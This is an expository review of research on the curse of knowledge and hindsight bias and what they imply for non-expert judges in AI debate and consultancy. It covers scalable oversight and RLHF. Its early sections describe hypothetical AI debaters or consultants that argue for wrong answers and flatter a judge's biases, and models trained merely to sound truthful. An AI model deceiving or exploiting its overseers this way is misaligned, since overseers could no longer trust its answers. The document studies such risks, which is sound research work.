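# The curse of knowledge and the limits of non-expert human judges in AI debate

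## The task of a non-expert judge in debate and consultancy

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of a better-informed person to overestimate what a less-informed person knows or will conclude. For example, a teacher may skip a step because it seems obvious. The less-informed person, in turn, often cannot tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. Both problems matter for AI safety, where researchers are studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, typically a person with no expertise in the subject, decides between them.

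### Why developers want people to judge what they cannot check

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful.

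How soon this happens depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks that a person can perform and so demonstrate. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard for the person to perform, but the person can still recognise success. In a third kind of task, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find, even with an explanation. AI models now work on tasks of this third kind. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026).

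These are also the answers that people most want from AI. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman gave the example of asking a model which molecules might treat a new disease. An answer of unknown reliability would be close to useless. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not evaluate unaided. It is still largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

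### Debate, consultancy and their baselines

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The original rules allow both to give the same answer, but experimenters usually assign them opposing ones. The verdict serves as a training signal, and after training the system can answer questions without a debate. A judge's mistakes therefore affect more than the question being debated, because the debaters learn from the verdicts how to win.

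Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. One AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so it is wrong on half the questions. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser is openly dishonest whenever its assigned answer is wrong.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person's exchange with a single model to consultancy, and the open version is closer to everyday use because an ordinary chatbot picks its own answer. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and chooses one without an adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used direct answering as a baseline that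 any useful method ought to beat.

A hypothetical case shows how debate and consultancy differ. A river floods a cellar, and the judge must decide whether the owner's insurance policy covers the damage. The AI systems have read all sixty pages of the policy, but the judge has read none of it. The correct answer is that the policy does not cover the damage.

Under consultancy, the AI system happens to be assigned to argue for yes. It quotes clause 4, which covers damage by water entering the building. When the judge asks whether there are exceptions, the consultant quotes one, for slow seepage through walls, and points out that this water came in during a single night. All of these statements are true, and the judge answers yes because he or she has no way of knowing what else is in the sixty pages.

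In debate, the first AI system opens in the same way, but its opponent quotes clause 19, which excludes water from any river that has overflowed. The first debater replies that clause 4 is the general promise and comes earlier. The opponent points out that clause 19 begins with "notwithstanding clause 4", so it limits that promise. The judge reads the two clauses and answers no. The judge did not need to know beforehand that clause 19 existed, because the opponent had a reason to look for it.

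### The premise that lies are harder to defend

Debate rests on the central claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They reason that the full justification of an answer is a branching tree of every point and counterpoint, far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows a single path through that tree. If a false answer has a weak point, a strong opponent can steer the debate towards it. They compare this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score after two strong players finish the game.

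"AI safety via debate" also gives a mathematical version, in which the judge is a fast procedure *H* that returns yes or no. Fast means that its running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the question. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. With one adviser, the test is whether some argument *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) return yes, which covers the class of problems called NP, those whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters, the test is whether there is an *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on, that makes *H* return yes at the end. Given polynomially many turns and perfect play, this reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem relies on an *H* that can be chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake, and human judges come with no such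 guarantee. The judge in the 2018 paper's one experiment was an image classifier, whose accuracy was 88.9% when debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit, against 59.4% when the pixels were random.

Irving and colleagues said that whether the central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued for testing it on people. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out could reach answers far beyond their unaided ability. A judge who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias would end up further from the truth, and a debater's best strategy would be to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not claim to know which side people fall on. Since the uncertainty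 is about human reasoning, they proposed experiments with people in every role, including as debaters, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

Researchers have largely studied that last condition. As Julian Michael explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they ask whether a method can raise non-experts to the level of experts, and treat success as evidence that it could help experts perform beyond their own level. This evidence is indirect, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable oversight when humans make systematic errors as an open research problem.

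### What a judge scores by always agreeing

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge could score with no effort by always agreeing with the AI system. On questions with two possible answers, that score equals the share of questions on which the system argues for the correct answer. In consultancy, it is 50% by design. In open consultancy with a model that is right 75% of the time, it is 75%.

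A judge who does some checking, accepting a share *a* of the correct advice and rejecting a share *r* of the wrong advice, has an accuracy of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Checking is more accurate than always agreeing only if the judge rejects more wrong answers than correct ones, that is, if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). The table shows the results for a judge who accepts 80% of correct advice and rejects 50% of wrong advice.

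| Method | AI argues for the correct answer | Judge who always agrees | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Open consultancy, weaker model | 75% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Open consultancy, stronger model | 94% | 94% | 78.2% |

The judge's skill is the same in every row, but it appears as a gain of 15 points in consultancy and a loss of almost 16 with the strong model. To avoid a loss with that model, the judge would have to reject wrong answers at nearly sixteen times the rate at which they reject correct ones. The actual result is probably somewhat worse, because a model that chooses its own side tends to be wrong on the harder questions.

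*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a result similar to the middle row. People answered difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. The main experiment used a newer model, which was also right 75% of the time, and included about twenty minutes of online research per question. Participants in that experiment were right 73% to 74% of the time.

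Even a person who outscores the model may not be catching its errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They suggest that some of the gain on the factual questions could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

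For these reasons, Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also consider it the cleaner comparison, because consultancy is artificially weak when the adviser must defend answers it would not endorse. Random assignment is still useful because it exposes the judge to many wrong answers, as a deceptive model would. Michael and colleagues also wanted debate and consultancy to start from the same even odds, although they acknowledged that a real model may be right more than half the time.

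A judge can also have high overall accuracy and still be useless for training. Someone who agrees with everything the strong model says scores 94% but rewards all of its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that open consultants persuaded AI judges about equally well whether the answer the consultants chose was right or wrong. Studies therefore need to report how often judges reject wrong answers as well as how often they are right overall. In debate, the judge cannot agree with both sides, and guessing at random scores 50%. But a judge who knows or guesses which answer the model would have given can still defer to it.

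### Missing information and missing expertise

In the insurance case, the judge did not have clause 19 but could understand it once the opponent quoted it. This is an information gap, in which the judge lacks a fact or text that the debaters have but could understand it if shown it.

Suppose instead that the cellar flooded from both a blocked drain, which the policy covers, and the river, which it excludes. Whether the insurer must pay may now depend on how courts treat a loss with two causes. The debaters can quote many rulings, and the judge can read them all without knowing which one governs the case. This is an expertise gap, in which the judge lacks the concepts or skill to evaluate the evidence even after seeing it.

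AI systems that surpass their supervisors will both know more and reason better than them, but a gap in knowledge is much easier to create in a laboratory. In 2018, when few systems were better than people at any suitable task, Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by hiding information from the judge. Michael and colleagues did this by letting debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could see only in short quotations. Bowman noted that if such a debate runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore them. Quotations alone would not let the judge answer a hard chemistry question without the debaters' help. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of debate's advantage in hidden-text experiments comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of answers. More recent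 studies have removed the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments.

Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never encountered these terms might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they left open whether people can do it reliably.

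### Three sources of a wrong verdict

With the simpler policy, the judge may answer yes even though the honest debater has found clause 19. The debater may have only quoted the clause, because anyone who reads policies for a living knows that an exclusion overrides a general promise. The judge does not know this, and weighs one clause against the other. The debater has misjudged what the judge knows. Irving and Askell describe a real example from an informal debate on whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater did not realise this, and so never corrected a misunderstanding that would have been easy to fix. In a later debate on another question, they let the judge interrupt throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove little, but the cause of the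 first judge's mistake is clear enough.

Alternatively, the debater may have explained the point adequately, and the judge may have a false sense of understanding. The judge followed each sentence and feels able to explain the policy, but could not say which losses it covers.

A judge who knows that an argument is beyond them may rely on other signs, such as a confident tone, exact clause numbers or the adviser's reputation. These can be useful, since trusting a model that is usually right will usually give the right answer. But they are poor evidence when a wrong answer would come with the same signs. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants, unable to resolve a legal question, leaned towards the AI's incorrect answer because AI is right more often than not.

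The curse of knowledge is only the first of these errors, in which the informed party misjudges the listener. A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge cannot project it onto others. The curse therefore affects debaters more directly than judges, because debaters decide which steps to spell out. It also affects experimenters, who already know the correct answers when they choose the questions, write the instructions and decide which mistakes a sensible judge would have avoided. It affects judges indirectly, when a debater leaves out a step. Judges can ask for that step if they notice it is missing, but a judge who wrongly believes they understand the argument has no reason to ask.

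## The curse of knowledge in theory and experiment

Research on the curse of knowledge grew out of research on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome or answer to think it was more predictable than it was. Hindsight bias distorts people's view of what they themselves would have expected, while the curse distorts their view of what someone else would have expected. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied both errors in 1975, before the curse had a name.

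### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. The passages described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two patients in psychotherapy. For each passage, the students gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. For the others, Fischhoff added a sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as the true one. He varied which outcome he reported, so most of these students received a false report.

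Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which evidence they considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this as the most relevant fact in the passage, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won considered it much less relevant.

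Fischhoff then asked other students to ignore the reported outcome and answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a final experiment, he asked students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guessers who had read an outcome gave it 8.7 points more than guessers who had not. This is the basic form of the curse of knowledge, since the report influenced the guessers even though they knew the other students lacked it.

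Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome, using 890 people, and found a clear bias, with an average effect size of *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which is compatible with a small bias. The third entry, by Pinto in 2024, also failed to replicate the effect, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data.

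Evidence from other hindsight tasks also points to a real but modest bias. Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judge how predictable research results were. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an average *d* of 0.40 among 608 people. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's older meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Almanac-style questions could produce unusually large effects.

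Part of the bias may come from how people understand the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first gave it an average probability of 59%. When the experimenters then asked them for a foresight estimate, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. People may therefore be able to set an outcome aside when a second, contrasting question makes clear that they should. However, Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

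However, both the successful replication and the Brazilian one tested what people believed they themselves would have thought. Neither repeated the experiment on guessing other students' answers, which is closer to the position of someone explaining a subject. Most of the evidence on how well people guess what others think comes from later work.

### A model of the informed forecaster

Economists had usually assumed that a well-informed person could predict what a less-informed person would think, and profit from the difference. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) challenged this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They called the failure to make this prediction correctly the curse of knowledge, a term they credit to Robin Hogarth, and gave it a mathematical form.

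Let *X* be the quantity that people are forecasting, such as a company's earnings. For a yes-or-no question, *X* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so a forecast of *X* is a probability. The less-informed person has a set of information *I*₀, and the better-informed person has a set *I*₁, which contains everything in *I*₀ and more. The best forecast of *X* from *I*₀ is *E*(*X*|*I*₀), where *E* means expected value. The better-informed person has to forecast that forecast, which is written *E*[*E*(*X*|*I*₀)|*I*₁].

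According to the law of iterated expectations, if *I*₁ includes *I*₀, then

*E*[*E*(*X*|*I*₀)|*I*₁] = *E*(*X*|*I*₀).

In other words, a better-informed person should predict a less-informed person's estimate using only the information the less-informed person has. Suppose a dealer looks at the top card of a shuffled pack and sees the queen of spades. A player who has not looked should put the probability that it is the queen of spades at 1 in 52. The dealer has all the player's information and can do the same calculation, so the dealer should disregard what they saw and predict that the player will say 1 in 52.

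Camerer and colleagues proposed that real forecasts fall somewhere between the two estimates:

*E*[*E*(*X*|*I*₀)|*I*₁] = *wE*(*X*|*I*₁) + (1 − *w*)*E*(*X*|*I*₀).

The bias weight *w* is how far the forecast lies from the uninformed estimate toward the informed one, as a fraction of the distance between the two. The forecaster follows the law if *w* is 0, and acts as if everyone else knew what they know if *w* is 1.

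In the example of the flooded cellar, suppose that novices who have read clauses 4 and 19 are 40% confident that the policy does not cover the damage, which is the correct answer, and that an expert is 100% confident. If the expert's *w* is 0.5, the expert predicts that the novices are 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% confident. The expert might well stop explaining, since listeners who were 70% confident would give the right verdict, but these listeners are only 40% confident and would give the wrong one.

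The expert's error is *w* times the distance between the two estimates, which is 30 points in this case. If the novices had been 80% confident, the same expert would have predicted 90% and been wrong by only 10 points. Even if *w* is constant, the error grows as the estimates get further apart, which matters for scalable oversight because the debaters may know far more than the judge.

### Traders who already knew the earnings

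Camerer and colleagues tested whether money, feedback or competition would remove the bias. They first asked 51 students at the Wharton business school to forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real but little-known companies. The students received reports containing each company's earnings up to 1979 and a description of its prospects, and were paid a dollar for each forecast within 10% of the true figure.

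Two months later, the experimenters ran two markets, each with nine students who had traded in experiments before. These traders saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They bought and sold assets that paid a dividend equal to the average forecast of the original students. To value an asset, traders therefore had to predict the forecasts of people who had not seen the actual figure. The instructions explained this, so the traders knew exactly what information the forecasters had lacked.

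Even so, market prices settled between the students' average forecast and the actual earnings. Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, shows how this could happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. This remark stands out mainly because it explains the rise, which the forecasters had not seen. A trader who knew the 1980 figure could easily think that any careful reader would add the 30 cents back and forecast about $3.67. Fischhoff's students had likewise found different facts important depending on which outcome they believed.

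To measure the effect of the market, Camerer and colleagues also asked 32 business students at the University of Chicago to predict the same forecasts without trading. All knew the actual earnings and received a dollar for each prediction within 10% of the correct value. Thirteen also learned the correct value after each prediction. Feedback did not change the overall bias, but the traders' predictions were only about half as biased as those of people who did not trade.

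The experimenters attribute the improvement to the more accurate traders, who made more than their share of bids, offers and trades. Prices therefore reflected their views slightly more than those of the other traders. But the traders and non-traders came from different universities, and the difference between them was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, so it is safer to conclude that competition helped than to rely on the exact figure of one half.

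The result on feedback is also limited because it comes from thirteen people and eight companies. Developers could train an AI debater on thousands of verdicts, so the result is better evidence about human experts than about trained AI systems. Even for people, the benefit of a market may not carry over to explanation, because a single expert explaining something to a listener has no better-calibrated colleague to offset their bias.

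The curse does not always harm the less-informed side. Camerer and colleagues point out that a seller who overestimates how visible a product's defects are may charge less for it. In bargaining experiments they cite, people who alone knew the size of the sum at stake offered more when it was larger, although they would have earned more by making the same offer regardless. A dishonest human debater might be at a similar disadvantage, since someone who knows where an argument's flaw is may expect the judge to see it too.

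### Paying for information that makes predictions worse

The best-known illustration of the curse is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 study, in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known tune for a listener, who had to name it. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports that the tappers thought their clues would be obvious, but the listeners rarely found the tune easy to identify. Popular accounts such as *Tappers and Listeners* say that tappers expected a success rate of 50% and listeners achieved 2.5%. These figures need some caution because the study was a doctoral dissertation, and even the 2006 paper cites it through a later work. The task is also extreme, because the tapper can hear the melody in their head but tapping conveys only the rhythm.

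Loewenstein and colleagues also asked whether people realise that knowing the answer will make their predictions worse. In their first experiment, fourteen students tried to solve a puzzle within ten minutes, and 99 others predicted how long a randomly chosen solver would take. About half of the predictors had seen the solution. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting those who never finished as taking the full ten minutes. Both groups of predictors underestimated this on average. Those without the solution expected 281 seconds, and those with it expected 216.

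Another 53 students chose whether their own pay would depend on a predictor who knew the solution or one who did not. On average, they expected informed predictors to earn more than uninformed ones ($3.43 against $2.77). Informed predictors actually earned less ($1.46 against $1.77), although this difference was not quite significant at the 5% level. Of the students, 33 chose an informed predictor. This majority is too small to show a general preference, but it shows that many students saw no danger in the extra knowledge.

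The second experiment used pairs of nearly identical pictures that alternated on a screen. In one pair, the shadow of a helicopter appeared in only one picture. Such changes are hard to find but obvious once someone points them out. Only 20% of the 66 students found the change unaided. Students who didn't know the answer guessed that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it. When the experimenters revealed the change beforehand, the average guess rose to 58%, and average earnings from accurate guesses fell from $1.21 to $0.45.

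For one of the pairs, students could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope containing the answer. Nineteen of the 66 did, and they guessed 55% on average and earned nothing from their guesses. Those who left the envelope closed guessed 35% and earned $1.49 on average. But students who reached this choice last, after doing the task both with and without the answer, guessed slightly better if they opened the envelope.

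In the third experiment, 59 new students repeatedly chose whose guess from the picture experiment would determine their pay. They paid a small fee each time they chose someone who had known the answer, which they did 29% of the time. After the third round, the experimenters began showing them the actual share of people who had found the change, and the proportion choosing informed guessers fell from 34% in the fourth round to 19% in the sixth. This is compatible with the 1989 result on feedback, because these students learned to avoid a biased adviser, which may be easier than learning to correct one's own bias.

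### Predicting what someone with a false belief will do

In the picture experiment, students had to imagine how hard something would be to notice. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) describes a simpler task, in which participants know exactly what the other person believes. Birch and Bloom told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

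Vicki has no reason to think the violin has moved, so participants' knowledge of its new location should not affect their answers. But participants who knew it was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it. Participants who knew it was in a purple container elsewhere in the room gave the red container a 19% chance. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults when it points to an action the other person could plausibly take.

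Birch and Bloom's study had about 50 people in each condition. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with a total of 3,074 participants. They compared the ratings of the red container, as Birch and Bloom had done, and found much smaller effects. The effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container fell from *d* = 0.47 to *d* = 0.20. The effect of plausibility, meaning the difference between knowing that the violin was in the red container and knowing that it was in the purple one, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. Averaged over all participants, the difference due to knowledge was about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 in Birch and Bloom's study.

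Other results raise doubts about whether the task measures the curse. In one of the seven experiments, participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one higher ratings, though their knowledge gave them no reason to. Across all seven, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not significantly reduce the probability that participants gave to the blue one, where Vicki had left it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that such effects may be too small to matter much in everyday reasoning about other people.

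Children seem to have more difficulty. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) gave 230 children aged three to six a similar task with four boxes. When the experimenter did not reveal where the object had gone, three-year-olds predicted where its owner would look as accurately as five- and six-year-olds did. However, the original box was then the only one the children could connect with the object, so some may have named it without considering what the owner believed.

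Camerer and colleagues' equation allows a rough comparison of the experiments on adults. The table uses 100% as the informed estimate and the forecasts of people without the answer as the uninformed estimate.

| What people predicted | Forecast without the answer | Forecast with the answer | Approximate *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other students' probability for a historical or clinical outcome | 25% | 34% | 0.12 |
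| Share of classmates who find a change in a picture | 30% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Chance that Vicki looks in the red container, original study | 23% | 34% | 0.14 |
| Chance that Vicki looks in the red container, seven later experiments | 21% | 26% | 0.06 |

The invented expert with a *w* of 0.5 would therefore be unusually biased in most of these tasks, though not far from the students who had seen the change in the picture. The bias probably varies because some forms of ignorance are easier to imagine than others. Vicki's beliefs about the violin fit into a sentence, which participants only have to remember. Someone who has seen the helicopter's shadow disappear has to imagine looking at the same pictures without noticing the change. Explaining an argument is probably more like the picture task, because the expert has to imagine reading a sentence without seeing what follows from it. But the estimate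 of 0.40 comes from one experiment with 66 students, so it is much less certain than the estimate of 0.06.

### Failed suppression and misplaced ease

Psychologists have proposed two main causes of the curse. One is a failure of inhibition, in which people try to set aside what they know but cannot fully suppress it while estimating what someone else thinks. The other is fluency misattribution, in which people mistake how easily an answer comes to them for a sign that it is widely known. Beattie and Beattie (2023) suggest in *Political polarization* that the two act together.

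The experts would make different mistakes in each case. An expert who fails to suppress clause 19 knows that the novice has not read it, but still lets it influence the prediction. An expert misled by fluency thinks about the novice's task, but reasons from "notwithstanding clause 4" to "not covered" without effort, so the task seems easy for others too.

Differences between age groups provide some support for the role of inhibition. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes a study of people aged 3 to 95, in which preschool children and older adults showed more bias than the ages in between. Both groups also tend to find it harder to suppress a response. But inhibition does not seem to explain all of the bias. In another study the paper reviews, children with more hindsight bias also did worse on false-belief tasks, even after the researchers controlled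 for inhibitory control, age and language ability.

The curse of knowledge varies with the kind of question, which points towards fluency as the explanation. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss a 1989 study by Hoch and Loewenstein, which found that knowing the solution biases predictions about insight problems but not about every type of problem. The solution to an insight problem looks obvious once someone has seen it, whereas the answer to a trivia question may be surprising, which is a useful sign that few people will know it. If the bias came from failing to suppress what one knows, knowing the answer should bias people in both cases. Fluency can explain the difference, because a surprising answer does not feel easy.

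Fischhoff's explanation suggests why suppression might be so difficult. He thought people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about an event. The outcome then changes how they see the rest of the evidence, so it is no longer a separate fact they can set aside. Diamond Shamrock's 30 cents is a good example. A trader could try hard to ignore the 1980 earnings and still think the remark about the acquisition was the most important line in the report.

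These explanations are compatible, and Ghrear and colleagues predict in their review that inhibition, working memory and fluency all contribute, in proportions that change with age. No experiment described here separates them in adults. The difference matters in practice because an expert who is struggling to suppress an answer may notice the struggle, while an expert misled by fluency has no such warning. This would help to explain why people in the picture experiment were willing to pay for the answer. But traders in the 1989 experiment could guess fairly well afterwards how accurate their predictions had been compared with those of others, so people may have some insight into their own bias.

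### When one's own knowledge is evidence about others

A natural objection is that people are often right to use what they know as evidence about what others know. Suppose that half the facts in a field are common knowledge, which 80% of people know, and the other half are specialist facts, which 20% know. Without further information, the best estimate of how many people know a particular fact is 50%. But if someone knows the fact, the probability that it is common knowledge rises from 50% to 80%, and their best estimate becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Someone who does not know the fact should estimate 32%. Both people are reasoning correctly, even though each expects others to resemble themselves.

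Similar reasoning applies to hindsight, because learning an outcome can teach people something about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the probability of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that draw is blue, the estimate for blue should rise, to about 57% if every mixture was equally likely at the start. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* mentions a related suggestion, that the tendency to misremember one's earlier judgements is a by-product of a useful process of updating knowledge.

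This objection is reasonable when people do not know what others know. Beattie and Beattie, for example, found that political partisans in Hong Kong and the United States overestimated how familiar their opponents were with stories from the partisans' own news sources. The partisans could not look up what their opponents had read, so they had good reason to use their own knowledge as a guide, even if they relied on it too much. Knowing the answer to a trivia question can similarly improve a prediction about what others know.

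This objection has less force against the 1989 experiment, because the traders knew what the forecasters had and had not read. Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 students who did not know the actual earnings to predict the original forecasts. Their predictions showed no systematic bias, while predictions by people who knew the earnings were systematically biased. This is evidence against the defence that the traders did not know how the forecasters would interpret the reports and so used the earnings as a hint about what a careful reader would conclude. If they had used the earnings in this way, knowing them should have made the predictions better.

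In the picture experiment, students who knew the change made worse predictions and earned less money, which is hard to explain if they were making good use of evidence. Thirteen students found the change on their own and guessed that 63% of their classmates would find it. Their own success was some evidence that the change could be found. Students who learned the answer from the experimenters had no such evidence, yet their average guess was almost as high, at 58%. Students who neither found the change nor received the answer guessed 22%, close to the true figure of 20%.

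If people simply assumed that others were like themselves, they should also overestimate how many others share their ignorance. *Children Are Cursed*, an earlier paper by Birch and Bloom, tested this by asking children aged three to five whether a puppet knew what was inside various toys. Children who had seen inside the toys overestimated the puppet's knowledge, but children who had not seen inside did not underestimate it. This asymmetry does not fit a simple rule of expecting others to be like oneself, although adults may behave differently from young children.

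Given this objection, a positive *w* is clearly a mistake only when the forecaster knows exactly what information the other person has. Otherwise, part of the apparent bias may be a sensible guess, especially if the two people are similar. A doctor guessing what another doctor knows has good reason to start from their own knowledge. An expert debater has much less reason to do so with a non-expert judge, because experimenters choose the judge for lacking what the debater knows.

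## How experts explain things to novices

In most experiments on the curse of knowledge, people predict what someone else will think. Experts explaining something also have to act on such a prediction. They estimate what the listener already knows, decide which steps to spell out and in what terms, and use the listener's replies to judge whether to go back over a point. A poor estimate does little harm if the replies reveal it. Expertise can interfere at each stage, although it does not always leave the listener worse off.

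### Estimating what a beginner will find hard

In *The curse of expertise* (1999), Stanford researcher Pamela Hinds studied how well people predict the time a beginner needs to learn a task. According to the training company OpenSesame, the task was using a mobile phone for the first time, for example to save and erase a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated how long beginners would take.

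Hinds tried two ways to make the experts' predictions more accurate. She asked them to recall learning the skill themselves, and she gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither worked. The first failure is easier to understand, because hindsight bias also distorts people's memory of their own ignorance. But the list gave the experts the information that experts seem to lack. Perhaps the problems looked minor to people who already knew how to solve them.

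The experts divided the procedure into as many steps as beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. In the flooded cellar case, a debater could likewise quote both clauses and point to the words "notwithstanding clause 4" without realising that those words are what confuse the judge.

Experts can also be wrong about which tasks are hardest. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary teachers what makes algebra problems difficult for pupils. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems. Pupils' results do not fit this belief. Suppose someone pays £11 for four identical notebooks and a £3 pen. A pupil who has never studied algebra can subtract 3 from 11 and divide by four to find the price of a notebook, but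 may not know how to solve 4*x* + 3 = 11. To a mathematician, the equation seems easier because the story has to be turned into an equation first.

The study is correlational, so the trainees who had studied more mathematics may have differed in other ways. But the belief was correlated with mathematical education regardless of which programme the trainees were in or whether they planned to teach.

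### Choosing the level of detail

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave to novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. For example, an expert might tell a novice to connect two components in series, while a beginner would say which wire goes into which hole.

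A second experiment tested the novices who received the instructions. Those taught by a beginner did better on the original task, but those taught by an expert did better on a different task in the same field. The experts' abstract statements were harder to act on at first, but they also applied to other circuits.

A judge in a debate is closer to the novice wiring the first circuit, because the judge has one question to answer. "Clause 19 limits clause 4" is enough for the judge to reach a verdict on the cellar. The general rule, "Specific exclusions override general promises", would be more useful for the next policy, but it may help less with this one if the judge is unsure what counts as specific.

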